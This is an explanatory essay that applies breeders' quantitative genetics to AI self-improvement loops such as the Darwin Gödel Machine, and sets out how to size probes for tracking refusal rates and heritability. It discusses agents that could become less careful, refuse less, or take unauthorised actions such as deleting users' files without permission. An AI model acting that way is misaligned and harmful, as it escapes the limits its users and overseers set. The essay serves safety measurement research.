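# How far short self-improvement loops can shift the safety of AI agents by selection

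## What self-improvement loops are and how selection acts in them

An AI agent is a language model wrapped in software that lets it act. This software, called a scaffold, consists of instructions (the prompt), a memory, tools such as a command line, and control code that determines when the model runs and on what input. A self-improvement loop repeatedly changes such an agent, scores the changed versions on a set of tasks, and builds on the ones it keeps. The score is typically the number of programming tasks solved, which leaves out safety behaviour, such as how often the agent refuses harmful requests or takes unauthorised actions. Safety behaviour may change anyway, because an edit that makes the agent quicker to run commands on programming tasks may also make it quicker to run them elsewhere.

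Breeders have long selected animals in a similar way, by measuring them, keeping some and breeding from those. They use quantitative genetics to predict how far this will shift the average of a trait, how far other traits will shift with it, and how much change to expect from chance. The calculations require parents, offspring and a measurement, all of which a self-improvement loop has.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

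*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that the builders of several later systems have compared with their own. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts from one agent, consisting of a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers set by training, never change. The loop changes the Python code around the model.

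1. The loop draws a parent from the archive, its store of working agents.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, picks one general improvement and writes it up as an issue for a programmer to fix.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code. The edited copy is a new candidate.
4. The candidate attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. If it can still edit code it attempts another 50, and the strongest candidates attempt 140 more.
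5. The candidate enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

The score matters in the draw that opens the next iteration. Each agent short of a perfect score gets a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks that the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.047, so the first is roughly ten times as likely to become a parent. After nine working children, the first agent's weight falls to 0.05, almost the same as that of the childless 20% agent. The archive also records each agent's parent, so anyone can search a finished run for signs of selection.

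Over 80 iterations, each yielding one candidate, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Only about half of the candidates could still edit code, so the final archive held around forty agents. Zhang and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the parent. Always editing the best scorer gave 39.7%, and always editing the latest working version, regardless of its score, gave 23.0%. They report repeat runs only on a cheaper benchmark, so some of the gap between 39.7% and 50.0% may be luck.

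The researchers warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". They monitored the agents' performance and code changes and found no harmful behaviour, but the loop selected agents using a score that would not have registered any.

### Single incumbents and retrained weights

Many loops keep no archive, only a single incumbent, and a candidate that doesn't replace it has no descendants. In the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, an agent edits the training script of a small language model, runs one training job and keeps the edit only if the score improves (*Rehearse*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported 700 experiments and 20 improvements from a two-day run. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) uses the same rule and deliberately tests one idea at a time, so each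 generation contains a single candidate.

In those cases, the loop revises a model's design or training code. *TDAD* (2026) applies the procedure to a coding agent's own toolkit, including its written instructions. In 15 rounds, the loop accepted 4 changes, and the share of tasks solved rose from 12% to 60%. The loop scored each round on 5 to 25 tasks, so solving one more or one fewer task changed the score by 4 to 20 percentage points.

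An incumbent loop selects more strictly than the DGM, and the rest of the run builds on whatever edits the winner has. If an edit raises the score but also makes the agent less careful, every later candidate starts out less careful until another edit undoes the damage. An archive still holds lineages without that edit, and any of them may supply a later parent. *DarwinX* (2026) argues similarly that early edits bias single-lineage agents, whose performance then plateaus.

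Other loops change the model itself. The agent attempts tasks, a filter keeps the outputs that score well, and further training on those outputs produces the next model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such updates with changes to the scaffold. Retraining is slower, more expensive and harder to reverse than editing the scaffold.

### Parents, offspring and generations

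What counts as a parent depends on what the loop copies.

| What the loop changes | What an offspring inherits | Parent | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording of the instructions | Agent whose prompt the editor rewrote | Agent running on the rewritten prompt |
| Code | The scaffold's files, tools included | Agent whose code served as the starting copy | Agent running on the edited copy |
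| Memory | Stored notes and the rules for retrieving them | Agent before a lasting update | Agent after it |
| Weights | The model's parameters | Model before retraining | Model after it |

Only lasting changes count. An agent doesn't pass on working notes that it throws away at the end of a task. It can also be unclear which agent is the parent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent revise its code after studying how an agent from another line handled the same task, but still records only the agent whose code changed as the parent.

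Loops that update a model's weights are the hardest to classify. A filter that keeps good outputs looks like selection, and Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses drift and selection in the text that models produce and learn from. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats training within one run as development, like an animal growing up, and selection as acting on whole trained models. For safety, the whole model seems the better unit, because a refusal rate is a property of an agent, not of a single output. On this view, a loop that trains one successor per round and always adopts it involves no selection among candidates, however strictly it filters outputs.

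A generation is one round of proposing, scoring and keeping. When a loop keeps an archive of versions, any line of descent is shorter than the number of rounds, because many rounds branch from old versions and produce nothing that later rounds build on. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) traced 121 runs of 100 iterations each, in which language models evolved programs, not agents. The median chain from the starting program to the best one had 4 parent-child steps on competitive programming problems and 6 on mathematical ones.

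### The breeder's equation

Selection changes a population when candidates differ in some trait (variation), offspring resemble their parents in that trait (inheritance), and candidates with more or less of it leave more offspring (selection). The DGM is designed to meet all three conditions for the score. Nothing guarantees that a safety trait will meet them, since it would have to vary among the candidates, persist through the next edit, and correlate with the score.

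The breeder's equation puts this into one line:

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the mean of the kept candidates minus the mean of all candidates. h² is the heritability, the share of the measured variation that descendants inherit. R is the response, the change in the population's mean from one generation to the next.

In a dairy example from Macmillan's *Predicting the Response to Selection*, a herd averages 80 litres of milk per cow per week. The farmer breeds from cows that average 120, so S is 40. Their daughters average 100, so R is 20 and h² is 20/40, or 0.5. The daughters inherited half of their mothers' advantage. The rest came from things that daughters do not inherit, such as a good year or better feed.

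Walsh and Lynch's textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* sets out when the equation holds. The equation works best over the first few generations, before selection has changed the variation it acts on, so it suits short loops. It also assumes that the mean would stay the same without selection, which is doubtful for a loop whose edits come from a language model.

### Selection, drift and mutation bias

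A safety trait can shift for three reasons. Selection shifts it if versions that score higher also tend to be safer, or less safe, than the rest. Drift shifts it because chance partly determines which versions leave descendants. Mutation bias shifts it if the edits change it on average, before the loop keeps or drops any version.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents all ran the same model and differed only in their prompts. In one simulated market, each agent paid for every token (roughly, every word) it wrote and lost nothing for a wrong answer. Bankrupt agents were replaced by agents with rewritten copies of a profitable agent's prompt. Over ten runs, mean output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents that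 wrote out less working got more sums wrong, so selection for brevity also lowered accuracy. Breeders call it a correlated response when selection for one trait changes another, and this is how selection on a task score could affect safety.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version that removed two agents at random each round and picked parents at random. On average, 6.7 of the 20 founding lines were left at the end. Chance alone had removed the others, along with any traits unique to them, a process called drift. Accuracy in the neutral runs rose from 38% to 67% without selection, though ten runs are too few to rule out luck (p = 0.12 after correction for multiple tests). In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. If the neutral rise is real, about half of that gain may not have come from selection.

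Another experiment gives reason to take mutation bias seriously. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional random mutation operator showed no comparable convergence.

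Those edits had no goal, whereas the editor in a self-improvement loop is trying to make the agent better. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent can improve this way without the loop using task scores. In each generation, a model writes seven modifications of one parent and combines the compatible ones into a single successor. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a relative of SWE-bench, the agent went from 60.0% to 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for the DGM in the same setting. In a single run with only one edit per generation, and so no alternatives to choose from, it still reached 81.7%. The full loop did not select for high scores, but it did select for working code by rejecting broken versions. Without those checks, the score ended at 59.4%.

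The DGM variant that always edited its latest working version also did not use the score to select versions, and it gained only 3 points. The comparison is loose because the model and benchmark were different, but it suggests that one loop's mutation bias poorly predicts another's. These figures all concern traits other than safety, so the size and direction of the same edits' effect on a refusal rate would have to be measured separately.

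Unlike an animal in a breeding program, a parent agent in the DGM makes the edits that produce its child. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that with repeated self-revision, the quality of future edits depends on the quality of the current agent. The mutation bias may therefore change during a run.

### Short runs and small populations

Breeding experiments can be large and long. The Virginia chicken lines began in 1957 from a cross of seven partly inbred lines, and researchers have since bred one line for high body weight and another for low, one generation a year. At first, they picked 8 males and 48 females to produce each line, from groups of roughly 150 to 250 birds, according to *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens*. *Imputation-Based Fine-Mapping Suggests That Most QTL in an Outbred Chicken Advanced Intercross* reports that by generation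 40, the heavy line averaged 1,522 g at eight weeks and the light line 181 g.

A self-improvement loop usually has tens of generations, a handful of candidates in each, and often a single founder. Few generations leave little time for a small response to add up, and judging by the chains of 4 to 6 steps that Pelleriti and colleagues found, the time may be even shorter than the number of rounds implies. With few candidates, one lucky survivor can shift the average a long way, so drift is large. A run with a single founder also begins with no inherited variation. The chickens' founders came from seven lines, but in the DGM every inherited difference that selection could act on had to come from an edit made during the run. Mutation bias does not have to wait for this variation and acts from the first edit.

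Selection in a short self-improvement loop may not shift safety at all, or not by enough to worry about. If the refusal rate falls between the first agent and the last, the cause could be selection, drift, mutation bias or any mixture of them. Comparing only those two agents can't separate these causes, because there is no unselected control. Breeders normally include one. *Selective breeding and selection mapping using a novel wild-derived heterogeneous stock* describes an experiment in which mice were bred for tameness alongside an unselected control group, and only the difference between the groups was counted as the response to selection.

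## Measuring a safety trait precisely enough to follow it

To follow a safety trait through a run, a researcher gives successive versions of the agent the same test, or probe, and compares their scores. The probe is usually a set of prompts, and the score is the share of prompts on which the agent behaves safely. The score varies even when the agent stays the same. With a small probe, this variation can hide a real change or look like one.

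### Choosing the behaviour and fixing the probe

A single overall safety score can miss a change in one behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained small models on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, but the share of safe answers fell by about 18 percentage points on questions about taking more resources or power than a task needs. A follow-up with new questions found a drop of 12 percentage points. It is therefore better to measure one behaviour at a time, such as refusals of harmful requests or unauthorised actions.

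A model's measured safety can also depend on whether it reasons before answering. One of Kaplan's models can run with reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, the version trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful gave safe answers to the resource questions 30 points less often than the version trained on correct advice. With reasoning on, the gap was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Edits to a scaffold may change how long the model reasons, so a probe should test both settings.

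The wording of the requests must stay the same throughout the run. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared four ways of framing the same 36 biology prompts. Refusal rates varied across framings by at most 6.7 points for Anthropic's models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models. If the loop edits the agent's instructions, those will change, but the requests, sampling settings and grading should not.

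The probe also has to stay outside the loop. If the loop selects on the probe, safety becomes part of the score. If the editor sees which requests the agent failed to refuse, it can write rules for those requests without changing how the agent handles others. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) let household agents gather experience on harmless tasks, then tested them on a separate set of harmful instructions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise lists fixed safety probes among the requirements for testing whether self-improvement erodes safety without an attack.

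### The standard error of a refusal rate

Suppose an agent refuses a share p of all harmful requests of some kind, and a probe contains n of them, picked at random, with one answer to each. The standard error gives the typical distance between the measured rate and p:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every evaluation result. The task score has a standard error too, and error in that score also affects which candidates the loop keeps.

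If a hypothetical coding agent refuses 90% of harmful requests, a measurement with ten prompts has a standard error of √(0.09/10), or about 9.5 points. The difference between two independent measurements has a standard error √2 times as large, about 13.4 points, because both contain this error. If the measured rate falls from 90% to 80% over a run, the agent has failed to refuse one more request out of ten, and the drop is only about three-quarters of that standard error.

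A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has an 80% chance of detecting a real change if the change is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For the invented agent and ten prompts, the change would have to be about 38 points.

The formula fails for small probes with extreme results. If the agent refuses all ten requests, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from this formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays realistic near 0% and 100%. For ten refusals out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. By the same method, an agent that takes no unauthorised action in 100 independent tasks could still have a true rate of up to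 3.7%.

### Several answers to the same prompt

A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, so researchers often sample several answers to each prompt. These answers are not independent evidence. If the agent nearly always refuses a particular request, another refusal of it adds little. With K answers to each prompt, the standard error becomes:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / (nK) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ))

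Here ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. The design effect, 1 + (K − 1)ρ, is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance. Every answer counts as a separate observation when ρ is 0, but extra answers to the same prompt add no information when ρ is 1.

If the invented agent gives four answers to each of 50 prompts and ρ is 0.4, the design effect is 2.2 and the standard error is 3.1 points. Treating the 200 answers as independent would understate the standard error as 2.1 points.

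### A ten-point fall that did not hold up

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a weak probe can produce a false safety finding. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on its own solutions to maths problems, in three rounds of 256 problems each. One version of the loop, known as STaR, kept solutions that reached the correct answer. Another kept solutions that agreed with the majority of the model's eight attempts. The researchers also ran a frozen copy of the original model through the same maths evaluations, so any change in its results had to come from measurement. Each round trained a single successor, so the experiment is relevant to measuring change but not to selection among candidates.

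A probe of ten harmful requests showed the STaR model's refusal rate falling by 10 points, which seemed to support earlier reports that such training erodes safety. But the rate did not fall steadily from round to round, a hint that the change was noise. The larger probe had 50 requests, on subjects from fraud to self-harm, with four answers to each. Xu and colleagues ran it three times on the same stored models and got these changes in the refusal rate, in percentage points:

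| Solutions kept for training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (STaR) | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Majority vote | −1.5 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

The models were identical in all three runs. Taken alone, the second run shows a significant fall under majority-vote training, with a 95% interval from −19.6 to −3.4 points, but neither of the other runs shows anything similar.

The design effect was between 1.8 and 2.8, so the 200 answers were equivalent to roughly 70 to 110 independent ones. The probe could not reliably detect changes smaller than 9 to 12 points. Xu and colleagues therefore declined to say whether self-training had eroded safety. They concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, which leaves open both no effect and one large enough to matter.

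Even the eleven-point bound is uncertain, because the probe would miss a real change of that size about one time in five. The second run's interval also extends well past eleven points.

The grading could also miss refusals, because it counted an answer as a refusal only if a stock refusal phrase appeared in its first 400 characters. A model that began to deflect requests in other words would have looked less safe. A bigger probe would have been affordable, since all the runs of this one and of a general-knowledge test together cost about $2, in a study that cost $3,171.

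### Why an unchanged model seems to change

Language models normally pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so their answers differ from one run to the next. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero removes most but not all of the variation. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the answers diverge from there.

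Xu and colleagues evaluated their frozen model twice on 200 maths problems at temperature zero. It seemed to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six others. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time instead of 64 at once cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

Refusals vary in the same way. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful requests, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Even at temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of the requests received different verdicts across seeds, with Qwen3-8B varying the most. For Llama 3.1 8B, most of the unstable requests were for copyrighted text, where it is less clear that the model should refuse. A probe full of borderline requests will therefore be noisy, but requests that every version firmly refuses can't reveal a small decline, so a useful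 probe needs some of both.

Some of the variation comes from the judge, usually another language model that decides whether each answer was a refusal. In Kaplan's tests, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. If the same judge makes the same mistakes on both versions, they largely cancel, but switching judges partway through a run would lose that protection. Ordinary standard errors leave out variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that they were 53% to 70% too small in applications that included safety.

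### Repeating the frozen control

A frozen control shows how much of a result would have appeared without self-improvement. *SEABench* (2026) pairs self-evolving agents with unevolved ones. Across all candidates, the evolved agents failed safety tests in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, and the unevolved agents failed in 833. A frozen control can't separate the effects of selection from those of editing, however, because its agents are never edited. That requires a neutral run, in which editing continues but survivors are chosen at random.

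One measurement of the control is not enough, because the control's result is also an estimate. Xu and colleagues encountered this when they measured new mathematical ability as the share of problems that a model solves after failing them in all 128 earlier attempts. When they compared the frozen model with itself, it appeared to have learned 7 of 25 such problems, each because of one correct answer in 128 attempts. Requiring at least two correct answers reduced the count to zero and seemed to fix the problem.

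But the researchers had eleven evaluations of the untrained model, one from the start of each training run or control. Pairing them in every order gave 110 comparisons, and across these the stricter measure still showed "new" ability on 5.8% of the problems. With only four evaluations, that figure could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used. The estimate settled to within two percentage points only with nine. A refusal rate is a simpler measure and may need fewer repeats, but a single repeat that shows no change is weak evidence of how large a false change can be.

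Kaplan repeated every measurement on 40 model configurations. On the resource questions, two runs of the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points. The difference looked statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as a 5% false-alarm rate predicts. Testing 20 versions from a loop in which safety never changes should therefore produce about one false alarm.

### Why prompts help more than samples

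The error in a measured change has two sources. Edits affect some prompts more than others, so the result depends on which prompts are in the probe. Answers to the same prompt also vary at random. If V₁ is the variance from the prompts and V₂ is the variance from the answers, then:

variance of the measured change = V₁ / n + V₂ / (nK)

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding answers per prompt shrinks only the V₂ term. The V₂ term depends on the total number of answers, nK, so spreading the same number of answers over more prompts does not reduce precision and usually improves it.

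In a hypothetical evaluation with 198 questions, Miller shows that sampling each question ten times instead of once would lower the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the same inputs, asking ten times as many questions once each would reduce it to 4.2 points while requiring the same number of answers.

Sampling more answers per prompt can still be worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that random variation in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. The three runs of the 50-prompt probe in *Phantom Gains* are consistent with this, since they differed by up to 11 points despite using the same prompts and models. More answers per prompt would have brought the runs closer together, but would not have shown whether the result held for requests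 outside those fifty. Extra samples make most sense when good prompts are scarce, for example when each one needs its own simulated workplace for the agent.

### Sizing a probe

The calculation should come before the run, while it is still possible to write more prompts.

1. Choose the smallest change worth detecting, δ, as a proportion (0.05 for five points).
2. Run a pilot that compares the original agent with an early edited version on the same prompts. For each prompt, subtract one result from the other, and call the variance of these differences V. Comparing the original agent only with itself would make V too small, because it leaves out the uneven effects of real edits.
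3. Calculate the number of prompts, n = 7.84 × V / δ². The 7.84 is 2.8 squared.
4. If n is too expensive, cut back on answers per prompt before cutting prompts. If it is still too expensive, accept a larger δ and report it with the results.
5. Fix the requests, settings and judge, and test the original agent again alongside each later version. Kaplan found that results for an unmodified model shifted by up to about 3 points between server instances.
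6. Analyse the differences prompt by prompt. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, handles repeated samples and power calculations.

Without a pilot, a researcher can calculate V as 2p(1 − p) if the two versions get different prompts and answer each one once. If they get the same prompts, V is roughly p(1 − p) by Wang's rule of thumb, though that rule comes from benchmarks of ability, not refusals. Detecting a five-point change in the invented agent would take about 564 prompts per version with different prompts, or 282 with the same prompts.

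The table gives the detectable change, in percentage points, for the invented agent, which has a 90% refusal rate and answers each prompt once.

| Prompts | Standard error of one rate | Detectable change, different prompts | Detectable change, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 38 | 27 |
| 25 | 6.0 | 24 | 17 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 17 | 12 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
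| 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

The top rows are optimistic because a refusal rate also becomes noisier when it falls far below 90%. The same-prompt figures are still close to what researchers have found in practice. For 35 prompts, the calculation gives 14 points, and Kaplan could detect changes of 11 to 23 points with a set of 35 harmful requests, depending on the comparison.

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many prompts, and following a whole run means repeating them for many agents. Giving 200 prompts to each of the forty or so agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's final archive would produce about 8,000 answers, and the probe would still often miss differences of less than six points between two agents.

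## Estimating how much of a safety difference is inherited

Suppose one candidate refuses 94% of the harmful requests in a probe and another refuses 88%. If the loop builds on the second candidate, its descendants will be less safe only if some of the six-point gap comes from something they inherit, such as a reworded instruction. The rest may be measurement error, which descendants don't inherit. Heritability, the h² of the breeder's equation, is the inherited share of such differences across a group of agents.

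### A ratio of variances

The variance of a trait describes how widely the agents in a group differ. It has two parts:

V_P = V_G + V_E

V_P is the variance of the measured trait. V_G is the variance from differences in what agents pass on, such as prompts, code or stored notes. (The G stands for "genetic".) V_E is everything else, including measurement error. Heritability is the ratio of the inherited part to the total:

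h² = V_G / V_P

Rosa (2023), in *Estimation of Basic Genetic Parameters*, gives heritabilities of 0.80 for human height and 0.05 for litter size in pigs. He warns that a heritability of zero does not mean that genes have no effect on a trait. For example, if a hundred identical agents shared a model, their refusals would be almost entirely due to that model, but the heritability of their refusal rate would be zero because any differences between their measured rates would be noise.

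### Why copying passes on the whole difference

Breeders use two versions of heritability. Broad-sense heritability, H², counts all the genetic variance, while narrow-sense heritability counts only the additive part, which comes from the average effects of single genes. The distinction matters because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. Walsh (2021), in *Resemblance and relatedness*, gives the example of hens that lay some eggs without a hard shell. The broad-sense heritability of this defect is close to one, so nearly all the variation is genetic. But ordinary selective breeding would hardly reduce the defect, because its narrow-sense heritability is very small.

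A calf gets only half its genes from each parent. If a breeder plots a trait in calves against the same trait in one parent, the slope of the best-fitting line is therefore half the narrow-sense heritability.

An agent copied from one parent starts with everything the parent had, including parts that work only together, such as an instruction to ask before deleting files and the tool that lets the agent ask. The slope therefore equals the broad-sense heritability and is not halved. Walsh (2018), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, writes the breeder's equation for clones as R = H²S. For copied agents, h² means the broad-sense figure.

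The loop edits each copy. If the effect of an edit doesn't depend on how safe the parent was, edits don't change the slope of the line relating offspring safety to parent safety. They scatter the offspring around the line, and their average effect, the mutation bias, moves it up or down. But the slope falls if edits tend to undo whatever was unusual about the parent, as they might if the editor rewrites the whole prompt each time.

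An estimate of how much of a safety difference agents inherit should compare parents with their own children, not with descendants several edits away, because including more distant pairs can lower the estimate. This happened in a study of HIV, *Parent-offspring regression to estimate the heritability of an HIV-1 trait* (Bachmann, Turk and colleagues, 2017), which compared the amount of virus in the blood of patients with closely related infections. The estimated heritability was 32% to 46% for the most closely related pairs, but fell to as little as 8% when the researchers accepted more distant pairs.

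### Regressing offspring on parents

The simpler method needs only a set of parent–child pairs and a probe result for each agent. If x is the parent's refusal rate, y is the child's, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the slope is:

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

*Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (2021) describes the same approach for simulated evolution, using robots' traits instead of animals'. With N parents and one child each, Rosa's formula for the standard error reduces to √((1 − b²)/N). A slope of 0.5 from 40 pairs has a standard error of about 0.14, so the heritability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.77. With ten pairs, it could be almost anywhere from zero to one. Even a fairly long run like the DGM's, with an archive of around forty agents, gives only a rough estimate. The slope for the DGM's task scores is about 0.65, but the slope for a refusal rate could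 be very different.

Errors that parents share with their offspring raise the slope. Rosa notes that breeders often regress offspring on fathers because mothers are more likely to share an environment with their offspring. For AI agents, the shared environment can be a server. If a researcher tests each parent on the same server as its child, and one server gives slightly higher refusal rates than another, the difference between servers will look like inheritance. Assigning agents to servers at random prevents this.

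Using the same prompts for both generations causes a subtler problem, because a child may inherit its parent's reaction to those particular prompts. To estimate how children inherit a general tendency to refuse, the researcher can split the probe's prompts at random and test parents on one half and children on the other.

### Comparing the children of several parents

The other method compares the variation between families with the variation within them. *Heritable gene expression variability and stochasticity govern clonal heterogeneity in circadian period* applies it to the daily rhythms of cloned cells, with several subclones of each parental clone forming a family. The subclones in a family were genetically identical, so the variation within families was mostly not heritable.

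Sibling agents are not identical. Each has its own edit, and its descendants will inherit that edit. To separate the effects of edits from noise, a researcher has to measure each child at least twice. With m children per parent and r measurements per child, an analysis of variance gives a mean square, a measure of spread, at each level: between parents (MS₁), between children of the same parent (MS₂) and between repeated measurements of the same child (MS₃). The variances follow from these:

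noise = MS₃

edits = (MS₂ − MS₃) / r

parents = (MS₁ − MS₂) / (mr)

h² = (parents + edits) / (parents + edits + noise)

The first three lines are the standard calculation for nested families, which Rosa applies to sires, dams and their young. The last line adapts the calculation to copied agents by counting the effects of edits as inherited.

Suppose the invented coding agent's loop has ten parents with four children each, and every child answers two separate sets of 100 prompts. If the mean squares are 57, 17 and 9 squared percentage points, the noise variance is 9, the edit variance is 4 and the parent variance is 5. The heritability of a result from one set of prompts is (5 + 4)/18, or 0.5. Counting only the parent variance would give 5/18, or 0.28, because it omits the differences the latest edits created.

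Bachmann and colleagues found that regression and the family method gave nearly identical results on simulated data. Regression takes less work for a finished run because the archive already contains the pairs it needs. The family method may require extra children, and it is no more precise with small samples. In one of Rosa's examples, ten families of five give a heritability of at most 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.3.

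### How a noisy probe lowers the estimate

Measurement error is part of V_E, so it lowers the estimate from either method. The table shows the size of this effect for the invented agent's candidates, assuming that their true refusal rates average 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points and that each candidate gets different prompts.

| Prompts per candidate | Inherited variance | Noise variance | Heritability |
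|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 9 | 18 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.91 |

The candidates pass on exactly the same differences in every row, so a low heritability may reflect a poor probe and is no reason to think that safety can't shift. If the loop selects on task performance, noise in a separate safety probe doesn't affect which candidates survive.

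In a regression of children's results on their parents' results, measurement error in the parents' results flattens the slope, while error in the children's results only makes the slope less certain. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore measure the parents more carefully than the children.

Averaging r independent measurements of each agent divides the noise variance by r. *Characterisation and mapping of a Globodera pallida resistance* uses this correction for potato clones, each tested four times for resistance to a parasitic worm. Walsh points out that heritabilities are comparable only if they come from the same amount of replication. A published heritability for a refusal rate would therefore mean little without the number of prompts and answers behind it. Reporting V_G alongside it would be more useful, because V_G doesn't depend on the size of the probe.

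### Where inherited variation comes from

In a run with one founder, V_G and h² are both zero until edits make the candidates differ. The mutational variance, V_M, is the variance that one round of edits adds.

In a loop with a single incumbent, every candidate in a generation is a copy of the same agent with its own new edit, so the inherited variance among candidates is V_M however long the run has lasted. An archive can hold more inherited variance because separate lines collect different edits. If the effects of edits are independent and add up, the variance between lines grows by V_M with each edit per line, so after five edits per line it is five times V_M.

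In the invented example, the edit variance was 4 and differences between parents added 5. If that loop kept a single incumbent, the variance between parents would disappear and the heritability with 100 prompts would fall from 0.5 to 4/13, or 0.31. Breeders face a similar trade-off. Walsh notes that selecting the best clones gives a larger response in the first generation than selecting animals or plants that interbreed, but leaves much less variation for the next.

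A frozen model limits V_M further. Edits to the scaffold can change what the model reads, which tools it can use and whether the control code blocks a command, but unlike retraining, they can't change the model's own tendency to refuse. That tendency is the same in every candidate, so it contributes nothing to V_G. If most edits concern viewing files or rerunning tests, the task score may vary a great deal while the refusal rate hardly varies. The rate of unauthorised actions may vary more, because the scaffold controls what the agent can do without permission.

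A researcher can estimate V_M before a run by having the editor produce, say, twenty children of the founder and measuring each one twice. Counting edits instead would be misleading, because language models that edit programs often return to structures they have already produced.

### Rare failures and the threshold model

For a rare harm, such as deleting a user's files without permission, a test may give only a yes-or-no result for each agent. Geneticists use a threshold model for yes-or-no traits such as diseases. Each individual has an underlying tendency, called its liability, which is normally distributed across the population. Part of the liability is inherited, and the disease occurs if the total exceeds a threshold.

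de Villemereuil, Schielzeth and colleagues (2016), in *General Methods for Evolutionary Quantitative Genetic Inference from Generalized Mixed Models*, give the formula for converting heritability from this underlying scale to the observed one. It follows in four steps.

1. Scale the liability so that its variance is 1. If agents fail at a rate p, the threshold is the point on the normal curve with a share p of the area above it. For p = 1%, it is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.
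2. Let z be the height of the curve at the threshold, here 0.0267. If every agent's liability rises by a small amount d, an extra share of about z × d crosses the threshold. One unit of liability is therefore worth about z units of failure probability.
3. Variances scale with the square, so an inherited variance of h² on the underlying scale becomes z²h² on the observed scale.
4. The total variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p). Dividing by it gives:

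observed h² = underlying h² × z² / (p(1 − p))

With an underlying heritability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, the observed heritability is 0.5 × 0.00071/0.0099, or about 0.036. For the same underlying heritability, the observed heritability is lower when failures are rarer.

| Failure rate | Height of curve, z | Observed heritability if the underlying one is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.399 | 0.32 |
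| 10% | 0.175 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.0267 | 0.036 |
| 0.1% | 0.0034 | 0.006 |

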